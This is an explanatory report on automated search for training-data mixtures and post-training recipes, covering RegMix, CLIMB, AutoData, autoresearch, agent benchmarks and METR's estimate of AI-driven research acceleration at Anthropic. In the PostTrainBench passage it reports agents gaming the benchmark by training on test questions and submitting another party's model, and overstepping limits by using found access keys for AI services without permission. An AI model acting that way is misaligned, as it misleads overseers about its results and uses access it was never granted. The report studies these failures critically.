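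Diao and colleagues say CLIMB has an "ability to iteratively self-improve", a phrase that could create legal problems under a ban on self-improving AI. The improvement from round to round is in a set of decision trees that predict benchmark scores. The search ends after the third round, and the large model trained on the resulting mixture is not used in another search.

### Averages in place of trained proxies

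Most of the cost of these searches comes from training a new proxy for every mixture. Belenki and colleagues trained one small model per domain instead, which they call a data expert, and averaged the experts' predictions. Suppose the web expert gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 and the code expert gives it 0.1. For a mixture of 60 percent web text and 40 percent code, the estimate is

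0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

which corresponds to a loss of about 1.08. The software stores each expert's probabilities once. After that, scoring another mixture takes only arithmetic.

The estimate is crude, and the paper's own theory explains why. A model trained on the whole mixture would give each expert's prediction a weight that depends on the preceding text. After a line of Python, it would lean almost entirely on what it had learned from code. The simple average keeps the weights at 60 and 40 throughout. As a result, it predicts the size of the loss poorly, but it ranks mixtures well, with a correlation of 0.91 from only seven models. It works even better as an extra input to a regression fitted on 25 mixtures:

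| Regression | Rank correlation using shares alone | Rank correlation with expert estimates added |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| RegMix's decision trees | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Gaussian process | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Data experts reduced the compute needed for the search, but people still define the domains and choose the goal. Belenki and colleagues assume that the domains are already sensible, and the choice of goal made a large difference in their results. Mixtures that minimized average loss on the training domains reached 35.2 percent accuracy on downstream tasks, slightly below the 35.9 percent from equal weights. Adding loss on examples of similar tasks to the goal raised accuracy to 38.3 percent.

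DeMix, the method in *Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), imitates training on a data mixture by averaging the parameters of trained models. It starts with one base model and trains a separate copy on each of seven datasets. To imitate a model trained on a mixture of 60 percent one dataset and 40 percent another, it adds 0.6 times each parameter of the first copy to 0.4 times the matching parameter of the second. The resulting model can be benchmarked without further training.

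This would fail for models trained separately from scratch, as Belenki and colleagues found, because parameters at the same position in two such models may not have the same function. DeMix works because the copies share a starting point and stay close to it. Their parameters changed by about 10 percent, and half of each copy's training text was general material. When Li and colleagues cut the general share to a quarter, the rank correlation with real training runs fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

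To check the merged models, the team trained 96 reference models on real mixtures for 50 billion tokens each. The merged proxies' ranking of those mixtures had a correlation of 0.81 with the reference models' ranking, and producing it took 211 billion training tokens in total. Ordinary proxies needed 1,344 billion tokens to reach 0.82, and with 224 billion they reached only 0.53. Both kinds of proxy are better at ruling out bad mixtures than at choosing between good ones. Among the best quarter of mixtures, the correlation was just 0.59 for merged proxies and 0.57 for the ordinary proxies trained on the most tokens.

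Each trial took little compute, so the team could test more candidates, but this helped only up to a point. The mixture chosen with 224 merged proxies had an average rank of 24 among the references, against 36.7 for equal weights, but with 448 proxies the rank worsened to 27.7. LightGBM again proposed the candidates, and the team refitted it over three rounds. People still cleaned and divided the data, and they decided that general knowledge, code and mathematics should count equally in the final ranking.

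### CausalMix adjusts the mixture to the data

A mixture that suits one dataset may not suit another, even when their domains have the same names. If the mathematics examples in one dataset are badly written, for instance, a model may do better with fewer of them. Finding this out with the methods above would require new proxy runs. CausalMix, the fine-tuning method of Tang and colleagues, is designed to learn from past runs how the best mixture depends on the data.

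The team trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model 512 times. For each run, they drew a pool of examples, gave the pool three scores, and chose a mixture at random. The scores come from other language models and measure how hard the text is to predict, how uncertain a model is at the hardest points of a chain of reasoning, and how well written the text is.

The analysis separates the effect of the mixture from the effect of the pool. One regression predicts a run's benchmark score from the description of its pool, and another predicts the run's mixture from the same description. The software subtracts these predictions from the actual values, then checks whether runs with a larger share of a domain than predicted also scored higher than predicted. This gives an estimated return for each domain, and in the simpler version of CausalMix the weights are proportional to the positive returns. Estimated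 returns of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 would give weights of 75, 25 and 0 percent.

On a model with 7 billion parameters, the best version averaged 62.3 percent on the kinds of benchmark it targeted, compared with 60.0 for equal weights. On benchmarks held back from the search, equal weights scored higher, 49.6 percent to 48.0. The method did transfer to a new collection of long reasoning examples in code and mathematics. Without any new proxy runs, it picked a mixture that scored 66.7 percent, compared with 63.8 for equal weights.

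With CausalMix, people no longer have to decide whether to repeat the search each time the data changes, but they still set the five domains and the benchmarks. One domain consists of safety examples, including requests that a model should decline, and its weight sets how much of the fine-tuning uses them. With 400,000 training examples, the small model's safety score ranged from 12.6 to 43.5 depending on which method had chosen the mixture. The five percentages therefore had a large effect on how safely the model behaved, though a legislator might regard setting them as harmless tuning.

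### A short list of numbers

In all of these methods, the proposer is a random sampler, a fitted formula or both. It can only vary the shares of the domains it is given. CLIMB's second and third rounds narrow the range of mixtures but add no new kind of candidate.

The output is also short: 17 numbers for RegMix, 21 for CLIMB's main experiments, seven for DeMix and five for CausalMix. As with DoReMi, a developer can read the list and change any entry before the expensive run begins. CLIMB identifies its clusters by number, so a reviewer must first open some documents to learn what each cluster contains, but this takes only an afternoon.

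The list omits some of what shaped the training data, though. CLIMB's 21 weights give the share of training data drawn from each surviving cluster, but they don't cover the 760 clusters that the team discarded using grades that originated with a language model. CausalMix's five weights similarly depend on scores from other models. A drafter who exempts the search for weights must therefore still decide whether the exemption covers an AI system's judgments about which text is worth including.

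## AI agents that write data-selection programs and whole recipes

RegMix and CLIMB search only over the shares of existing domains. Because a language model can write code, a search can use one to propose whole programs as candidates, while the rest of the loop stays the same. The proposer in such a search is usually an AI agent, meaning a language model that can run commands, read the results and choose its next step with little human help.

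### Autoresearch: an agent that edits training code

The best-known example is *autoresearch*, by Andrej Karpathy (2026), one of OpenAI's founding employees. Karpathy gave an agent a small working setup for training a language model and let it experiment overnight. The project has three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it, including the architecture. A person writes the third, which is a page of plain-language instructions.

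Every training run lasts five minutes, so the agent can try about 12 changes an hour. The score is bits per byte on unseen text, a form of loss that does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. If a change lowers the score, the agent keeps it and builds on it. Otherwise, it discards the change.

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, they cut training time by 11 percent. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* gives the time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, as 2.02 hours before the changes and 1.80 hours after. Some of the changes were ordinary tuning, such as a new schedule for weight decay, but others went beyond adjusting existing settings. For example, the agent found that a scaling factor was missing from the attention mechanism, which determines how much each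 earlier token counts. Without that factor, the mechanism spread its weight too widely. A conventional search could have tuned the factor only after a person had noticed that it was missing.

Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML. Karpathy replied that earlier automated architecture searches were far weaker, because here a language model writes "arbitrary code", learns from past experiments and can use the internet. The critics have a point, because Karpathy's own announcement, which Garry's List reproduces, describes an agent that "finds better settings" of the architecture, the optimizer and the hyperparameters, which is close to a definition of AutoML. Karpathy also has a point, because the agent differs from earlier searches in what changes it can propose. Kahn adds that the agent was improving a much smaller model, not its own training.

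Other teams have used agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model quickly. METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, considers such contests useful evidence because they resemble real AI research and allow a comparison with human progress over time. In speedrun experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents combined many ideas about optimizers and schedules, then removed components one at a time to see which were necessary. One thorough round of removal, which also retuned some settings, cut about 20 training steps from the record because some of the accumulated changes were harmful.

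### AutoData: an agent that chooses documents

Autoresearch leaves the training data unchanged. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the training code fixed and lets an agent write programs that select documents. It uses nanochat, the small training project from which Karpathy derived autoresearch. Switching nanochat's corpus to ClimbMix had already cut its training time by about 27 percent, more than most changes to the architecture. But the standard run uses only about the first 2 percent of ClimbMix, so a better subset of similar size might help further.

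The pool contains 553 million documents, and each program must return exactly 14,374,266 of them, or about 2.6 percent. The programs work from a feature bank, a table of measurements of the documents:

- **Wording:** the document's length in tokens, and the share of its short token sequences that are distinct, which is low for repetitive text.
- **Category:** one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as a news article or a list of questions, assigned by classifiers.
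- **Perplexity:** how hard the text is to predict for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model.
- **AI annotations:** counts of false claims, reasoning steps and invalid reasoning steps, all from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. These cover only about 4.5 million documents.

The agent builds on AIDE, an earlier system that treats machine-learning engineering as a search over code. A language model writes a program, software runs it, and the model uses the score to revise it or try something else. In AutoData, each step goes as follows:

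1. The language model reads a summary of earlier programs and their scores, then writes a new selection function.
2. The function selects its 14.4 million documents.
3. The software draws 880,000 of these at random and trains a proxy model with 125 million parameters on them.
4. It repeats the training with different random seeds, for four runs in all, and reports the result to the language model.

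The seed sets the random elements of training, such as the model's initial weights. Using four seeds makes it less likely that a program wins by luck. Each proxy run takes about ten minutes on one H100, a data-center processor, and the four runs happen in parallel.

Meng and colleagues ran two 200-step searches with each of three proposers: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. One search aimed to minimize bits per byte, and the other to maximize CORE, the average accuracy on 22 tasks, adjusted for guessing. The six searches produced 1,200 candidate programs. They describe the search as overnight, but 200 ten-minute steps run one after another would take about 33 hours. The best program for bits per byte appeared at step 93, after roughly 15 hours.

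### How one discovered program works

GPT-5.5 wrote both of the winning programs. The one that did best on bits per byte is only about 20 lines long, apart from helper functions. It first picks a third of its documents, about 4.8 million, entirely at random. This random backbone keeps the selection close to the original corpus. For each of the remaining 9.6 million places, the program draws three candidates at random and holds a contest between them, using this score:

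score = diversity + predictability × (diversity + 1)/2 + length + density

The program rescales diversity and predictability to lie between −1 and 1. Predictability is high when the text has low perplexity, which often indicates fluent writing, but repeated boilerplate is also easy to predict. The factor (diversity + 1)/2 is close to zero for repetitive text, so such text gets almost no credit for being predictable. The terms for length and density (characters per token) are zero for a typical document and lower the score of an unusually long, short, dense or sparse one.

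Suppose the program draws these three documents, with invented values:

| | Varied and easy to predict | Varied but hard to predict | Repetitive and easy to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Predictability | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Gate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Length plus density | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Score | 0.94 | −0.10 | −1.02 |
| Chance of selection | 67% | 24% | 9% |

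The program adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and selects the document with the highest total. With this kind of noise, a document's chance of being selected is proportional to the exponential of its original score. A strict cutoff would have excluded every document like the repetitive one, which here still has a 9 percent chance, compared with 33 percent in a fair draw.

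Before adding the noise, the program also subtracts up to half of the average score for the document's topic and format, so that categories with high scores don't crowd out the rest. In the example, this changes nothing if all three documents belong to the same category.

The other winning program, from the search that maximized CORE, selects half of its documents at random. It also uses a document's position in the corpus, which the feature bank does not list, as a sign of quality. It divides the corpus into about 3,800 consecutive blocks and favors documents from blocks whose sampled documents have high average scores.

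### What the programs achieved

Meng and colleagues tested both programs on models of five sizes, with three training runs per size. The adapted version of RegMix used the 24 topics as domains and trained 128 proxy models. The table gives average bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Model size (parameters) | Random sampling | Adapted RegMix | AutoData, tuned for bits per byte | AutoData, tuned for CORE |
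|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9550 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8529 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7848 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7401 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7124 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 |

At each of the four smaller model sizes, at least one of the two AutoData programs beats random sampling, but never by more than 0.2 percent. The paper's claim of a win at all four sizes depends on picking the better program at each size, because each program alone wins at only three. At 1.3 billion parameters, both programs are worse than random sampling, by less than the standard deviation of the random runs (0.0011).

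None of the gains in CORE score was statistically significant. At 1.3 billion parameters, the program tuned for CORE raised the score from 0.261 to 0.273. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.006 for random sampling and 0.013 for the program, so the gain was about as large as the variation between the program's own runs. At 537 million parameters, random sampling scored highest.

RegMix did worse than random sampling on bits per byte at every size. Two standard filters, one based on perplexity and the other on a quality classifier, did even worse. Meng and colleagues conclude that methods designed for rawer text work poorly on a corpus that is already well curated. The test also favors random sampling, because the validation text comes from ClimbMix. A random sample of ClimbMix closely resembles that text, and any selection rule shifts the training data away from it. This may be why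 the most successful programs stayed close to random sampling. Gemini's best program chose 85 percent of its documents at random, and Claude's mostly sampled at random within each category, with small penalties for very short or spam-like text.

Richer features did not clearly help either. In a separate experiment on the annotated documents, GPT-5.5 reached 0.9505 bits per byte with all eight features and 0.9502 to 0.9504 with a single group of them, against 0.9518 for random sampling. Gemini's annotations gave the best result, but these differences are smaller than the ordinary variation between random samples. Neither winning program used the annotations.

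### Twenty-four weights and a space of programs

Despite the modest results, AutoData searches a broader space than the adapted RegMix, which can vary only the shares of 24 topics. In steps of ten percentage points, those shares allow about 93 million mixtures, but none can give a good science article more weight than a bad one. AutoData's selection programs can express all of these mixtures. They can also compare documents within a topic, let one feature change the effect of another, and use features they compute themselves.

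In this larger space, the choice of language model affected which kinds of rule AutoData tried, whereas in ordinary tuning a better proposer mainly finds a good value sooner. In the searches that minimized bits per byte, GPT-5.5 used small contests like the one above in 91 percent of its programs. Claude and Gemini never used them and tended to fill a quota for each category instead. GPT-5.5 and Claude used topic labels in about 90 percent of their programs, and Gemini used them in 1 percent.

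Reviewing the result is also harder. A reviewer can read twenty lines of code as quickly as a list of 24 shares, but can't tell from the code alone what the program will select. The density term, for example, might penalize text in dialect, because tokenizers tend to split unfamiliar words into more pieces. To find out, the reviewer would have to run the program and compare the documents it keeps with those it rejects.

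### Agents often fall back on adjusting a mixture

Agents do not always use this freedom. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Curation-Bench, which tests general-purpose coding agents on the whole cycle of choosing data, training and revising. An agent can inspect the data pool, write selection scripts and submit datasets, but it cannot change the model, the training recipe or the tests. Software checks every dataset for overlap with the test questions.

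The main task was to choose 10,000 of 665,000 examples to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. Each agent had ten attempts per session.

| Training data | Average score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 10,000 random examples | 31.9 |
| 10,000 chosen by ICONS, a published method | 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by LESS, a published method | 33.6 |
| 10,000 chosen by Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 |
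| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

So the agents matched specialist methods in a few attempts. Of more than 500 attempts, fewer than ten crashed for reasons within the agents' control. In another task, choosing captioned images to pretrain a small vision model, Claude Code scored 0.166, while the best existing filter scored 0.147.

The agents' weakness was in how they searched. Kang and colleagues describe one Claude Code session attempt by attempt. The first two attempts introduced new kinds of selection policy. Although the agent could write any program, it spent the other eight adjusting the data mixture by trial and error, changing how many examples came from each source. The last attempt raised the best score from 33.70 to 33.74.

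Giving the agent a list of strategies or a set of research papers changed its plans more than its code. Requiring it to adapt a published method on every attempt had a larger effect, raising the share of attempts with a new kind of policy from 27 to 67 percent. In one session, the agent found an effective combination of steps. It selected examples on which the model had high loss, then dropped those with the very highest loss, which were likely to be noise. This scored 34.9, more than the published methods achieved with ten times as many examples, but the average across sessions was 34.0 and the lowest score was 32.6.

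Requiring the agent to cite evidence for each change lowered the average score to 32.9, even though the agent cited evidence in 91 percent of its attempts. Average scores improved with more attempts and were still rising at 50 per session. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these tests and may search more widely. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) similarly found that agents designing synthetic training data did not consistently turn feedback into better strategies.

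### Agents that rewrite or create the text

Agents can also alter documents as well as select them. In an extension of Curation-Bench, Claude Code chose 10,000 examples and had another AI model rewrite them. Performance depended heavily on the rewriting model. The score reached 34.7 after 20 attempts with Qwen3.5-9B, but only 33.6 after 25 with the smaller Gemma 3 4B.

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) used a similar loop on pretraining data. For each category of web text, a system of AI agents examined samples, identified problems, wrote a cleaning strategy and revised it after feedback. Applying the final strategies produced a corpus of 504 billion tokens. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) reports that strategies refined in this way beat weaker automated ones by 2.93 points. Testing each candidate strategy at full scale would take thousands of processor hours, so the *Data Darwinism* system judged candidates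 on samples of cleaned text. In both projects, the strategies converged on a fairly conservative approach that removed noise but kept material that matters in a particular field.

Agents can also curate data for training other agents. In *CurateEvo* (2026), a coding agent revised a program that prepares records of AI agents at work, some from real users' sessions. After each revision, the same base model was trained afresh on the program's output, using the same recipe.

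Meta's *Autodata* (2026), a separate system from AutoData despite the name, has an agent write new training examples, inspect them and revise its method for producing them. Meta then trained the agent to produce better data, and reports a larger improvement than it got without this training. The agent that proposes the data therefore improves too, whereas AutoData's language models did not change between step 1 and step 200, and only the summary of past results grew.

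Such data is hard to judge because a training run gives one score for a whole batch and does not show which examples helped. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests agents that write training tasks, therefore grades each task before any training, using a rubric that the agent cannot see.

### Agents that put together whole recipes

Post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant, is short enough for agents to attempt in full. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100. The agent must find or create the data, choose a training method, write the code and submit a trained model. In the first results, agents fell short of the developers' own post-trained versions, which averaged 51.1 percent across seven benchmarks, but sometimes beat them on narrow targets. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Gemma model to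 score 89 percent on a test of calling software functions, higher than the official version.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a model that someone else had already post-trained, or using access keys they found for AI services to generate data without permission. A search that only chooses among five learning rates can't cheat in these ways. The risk comes from giving the proposer tools and a wide choice of actions, and someone who looked only at the improved scores would not notice the cheating.

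Scores have since risen. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, list an official score of 33.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 on an updated version of the benchmark, compared with 7.5 for the base models and 51.1 for the developers' versions. In their own tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 36.4. The typical failures they describe are training on too few examples, trying one recipe after another without examining what went wrong, and mishandling the marker that ends a response, so that the trained model doesn't stop writing at the right point. With GPT-5.5, only 21 percent of completed training attempts produced an improvement.

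More structure can prevent some of these mistakes. *AutoTrainess* (2026) gives agents written procedures for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation, and these agents outperform ones that have only a command line. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses more structure. An agent first writes a menu of datasets, processing methods, mixtures and training settings for the task. A language model then suggests combinations from the menu, and Bayesian optimization picks which one to use in the next training run. The menu can grow during the search, for instance when the system generates new examples to correct the latest model's mistakes.

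With a 4-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 53.8 percent across six benchmarks, against 40.8 for the best competing agent. The search had access to at least some test questions from every benchmark when it compared recipes, so the absolute score may be somewhat inflated. Replacing the language model's suggestions with random combinations from the same menu lowered the score only to 50.2, while removing both the menu and the ready-made training workflow lowered it to 40.3. Setting up the search well therefore mattered more than proposing clever combinations, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the agent's menu from that of the workflow that people supplied.

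This method is hard to classify under a tuning exemption because, although its final stage is a conventional search over a finite list of options, an AI system wrote much of that list.

### What people still decide

These systems differ in how much they leave to the agent:

| System | What the agent can change | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Architecture, optimizer, settings and training loop | Data, score and time per run |
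| AutoData | The program that selects documents | Corpus, feature bank, number of documents, training settings and score |
| Curation-Bench | Choice of examples and, in one version, their wording | Pool, number of examples, model, training recipe and tests |
| Structured Recipe Optimization | Datasets, processing, mixtures and training settings | Types of choice, workflow, base model, benchmarks and time |
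| PostTrainBench | Data, training method and code | Base model, benchmark, hardware and time |

People choose the score in every row, which gives them considerable control because the agent works toward whatever they measure. With AutoData, the same language model produced two different programs for two different scores. But this control is indirect, and neither score measures which subjects or writers a program leaves out. People using AutoData no longer choose the form of the selection rule or how its features interact, and with PostTrainBench they don't choose the training data or the algorithm either.

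Karpathy expects all the leading labs to adopt this approach. Groups of agents would tune small models and then try the most promising ideas on larger ones, while people would contribute "optionally" and "on the edges".

Laboratories can also train agents for this work. Gao and colleagues automatically built 281 post-training tasks, mostly from research papers, and recorded advanced models attempting them. They kept 324 sessions that improved the target model and avoided common mistakes, then fine-tuned an open model with 35 billion parameters on those records. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 in the same setup. The fine-tuned model can post-train smaller models, but the team did not use it to train an improved successor to itself and leaves that for future work.

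## Whether the gains carry over to larger models and later generations

Most recipe searches end after one generation. Developers use a small model to choose a recipe, then train a larger model with it, and the larger model plays no part in the next search. How much a tuning exemption matters therefore depends on whether the gains persist in the largest models and whether they build on one another across generations.

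### Rank invariance

RegMix relies on rank invariance, the assumption that data mixtures rank in the same order for small models as for large ones. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that DoReMi and similar methods also rely on it, since they take the mixture found with a small proxy model and use it unchanged to train the larger model. A proxy only approximates the larger model, so some error is inevitable.

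Many searches over data mixtures find the best mixture for a small model and apply it unchanged to larger ones. Engineers don't assume that learning rates carry over this way; the K2 Team lowered them for larger models.

The strongest support for gains carrying over to larger models comes from RegMix, whose 1-million-parameter models ranked mixtures almost perfectly for models a thousand times larger. But that ranking was by loss on a single domain, general web pages. Belenki and colleagues likewise found that small proxies rank mixtures roughly correctly when the goal is loss on one training domain. When the goal combined many domains, including some absent from the training data, larger proxies and longer training helped a great deal. This may be because a combined goal involves trade-offs. More code and less web text will improve one loss and worsen another, and the net effect can switch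 from harmful to helpful if a larger model gains more from the code.

A developer who wants a generally capable model therefore needs bigger trial models, which reduces the savings. For their billion-parameter models, Belenki and colleagues used trial models with 280 million parameters, trained on 5 billion tokens. Each took about 1,400 times as much computation as one of RegMix's, estimated by multiplying parameters by tokens.

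### How the best mixture can shift

*AutoScale* (2024) found that the best data mixture changes as the amount of training data grows. Sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers helped most in short runs and much less in longer ones, where varied web text kept reducing the loss. A mixture chosen with a briefly trained proxy model would therefore contain too much Wikipedia for a longer run.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the loss that training can remove has one part for reference text and another for web text, and that the two shrink at different speeds:

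removable loss = 1/r + 2/√w

Here r and w are the billions of tokens of reference and web text in the run. At the best split, an extra token of either kind must reduce the loss by the same amount. The slopes are 1/r² for reference text and 1/w^1.5 for web text, so they are equal when r = w^0.75. As the run gets longer, r grows more slowly than w.

| Total tokens (billions) | Best share of reference text | Best share of web text |
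|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 24 | 33% | 67% |
| 320 | 20% | 80% |
| 11,000 | 9% | 91% |

In a trial with 2 billion tokens, the equal split beats a mixture with 80 percent web text, with a removable loss of 3.00 against 4.08. Rank invariance fails in a run with 320 billion tokens, where the equal split has the higher loss, 0.164 against 0.141. This kind of failure wastes computation but still produces a usable model. A developer who trusted the trial would train on 320 billion tokens to reach a loss that the best mixture could have reached with about 242 billion, a quarter fewer. Mixing laws that account for the length of training can correct some of the error.

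### Mathematics and code

Li and colleagues argue that searches with very small proxies often fail on mathematics and code because the gap in ability between the proxy and the target is too wide. Their measurements are more mixed. They compared short proxy runs with the same 96 reference models they used to test their merged proxies. The short runs followed the team's setup for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so the comparison tested the effect of short training more than that of small size. The table gives the rank correlations.

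| Benchmarks | All mixtures, 2 billion tokens per proxy | All mixtures, 12 billion | Best quarter, 2 billion | Best quarter, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.97 | −0.20 | 0.97 |

The short runs ranked the mixtures well on mathematics overall, probably because even a brief run is enough to distinguish a mixture with almost no mathematics from one with plenty. They did not help rank the best quarter of mixtures, where the correlation across 24 models was −0.20, which is hard to distinguish from no relation. Six times as much training fixed this for mathematics but not for the general benchmarks.

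It can be hard to say whether a search over mixtures has failed. With the shortest proxies, RegMix chose a mixture that scored 14.8 percent on mathematics, compared with 9.6 percent for equal weights. Code rose from 18.3 to 19.1 percent, and general performance slipped from 59.0 to 58.7 percent. RegMix's average rank among the reference models was still slightly worse than that of equal weights (38.0 against 36.7), because the 0.3-point loss on the general benchmarks lowered its rank there by 43 places. A developer who mainly wanted better mathematics would nonetheless have preferred the RegMix mixture.

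Almost all the target models in this research have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and they are trained on a small fraction of the text used for a leading model. Some gains disappear well below that size. The programs AutoData found had a slight advantage in loss, but it was gone by 1.3 billion parameters. Companies that train the largest models may well have better evidence from private runs, but published results don't show how much of a mixture's advantage remains at that scale.

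### One gain or a series of gains

Even a large gain matters less if it happens only once. Suppose a better recipe makes training 20 percent more efficient. Each later generation's search might yield half the previous gain, or it might yield another 20 percent. The table shows the gains multiplied together.

| Generation | Total if each gain is half the last | Total if each gain is 20% |
|---|---|---|
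| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 6.19 |

If the gains keep halving, the total never passes about 1.46, however many generations follow. Steady gains have no such limit.

A search over a fixed list of domains is likely to resemble the first pattern. For a given model and amount of training, some mixture is best, and once a search has found it, more searching can't improve it. DoReMi had nearly reached that point by its third round on GLaM. Something similar may have happened with nanochat, where switching to ClimbMix seems to have helped far more than the agents' later search within it. This comparison is rough because the first gain was measured in training time and the second in loss.

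The second pattern would not prove that AI was improving itself, because human engineers might also find gains of 20 percent per generation if their employer kept hiring and buying processors. Wen's distinction between repeated optimization and recursive improvement implies that, for AI to be improving itself, the gain in one generation would also have to make the next search more productive.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

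METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides broader evidence on how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data included employee surveys and the scores of unreleased models.

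METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

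The estimate also depends on models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress except for a single jump at Claude Mythos. Recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only 20 percent without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

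Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. The redacted material covers key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

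Accounts differ slightly on who commissioned the report. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, says Anthropic did. Bot Mutiny says METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. METR (2026) had already evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under what it called an "unpaid agreement for AI R&D assessment". The financial incentive was therefore weak, but METR depended on Anthropic for access, and it acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

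The main limitation for recipe search is that METR measured AI assistance in research as a whole, including writing and debugging code, running experiments and analyzing results. Anthropic gave METR data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, but the published report has no acceleration figures for individual stages of training. Automated recipe search could therefore have contributed a lot to the doubling, or almost nothing.

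METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, which suggests that agents were not designing Anthropic's most important training runs by themselves. Researchers did describe "signs of life", early hints that such contributions might come soon.

### From faster research to compounding gains

If the pace of progress doubled over one year and then stayed there, each year would bring two years of progress at the old rate, but progress would compound no more than it did before. Compounding in the strong sense requires the pace to keep rising because better models do better research.

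Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this could happen very quickly. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument starts by splitting progress into two factors:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

A compute multiplier is an improvement that gets the same result from less computation. A recipe that reached a given accuracy in half the training would count as a multiplier of two. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate while overall progress doubles, the multipliers must be improving more than twice as fast. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from training compute. The required speedup is then

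(2 − s) / (1 − s)

This equals 2.5 if training compute accounted for a third of earlier progress and 3 if it accounted for half, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. Cotra then uses a wider range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and its causes.

Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of each. To double or triple output with the same supply of experiments, labor must become four to nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find, and they run out sooner when research speeds up. Cotra therefore guesses that labor at Anthropic is now about ten times as productive, close to the roughly twelvefold speedup that staff informally report.

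In this model, an AI that made researchers ten times faster would raise output only about 3.2 times if there were no extra processors for trial runs. This limit especially affects recipe search, because scoring each candidate requires training a model. GPT-5.5 can write a selection program much faster than a person can, but AutoData still had to train proxies at every step. Better proxies would ease the limit, and agents might discover them.

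Diminishing returns mean that AI must speed up researchers more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra expects it to, because each improved model helps its users find the next improvement sooner. An extrapolation that Cotra calls naive leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the evidence that matters most to whether the gains compound.

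### Why skeptics doubt it

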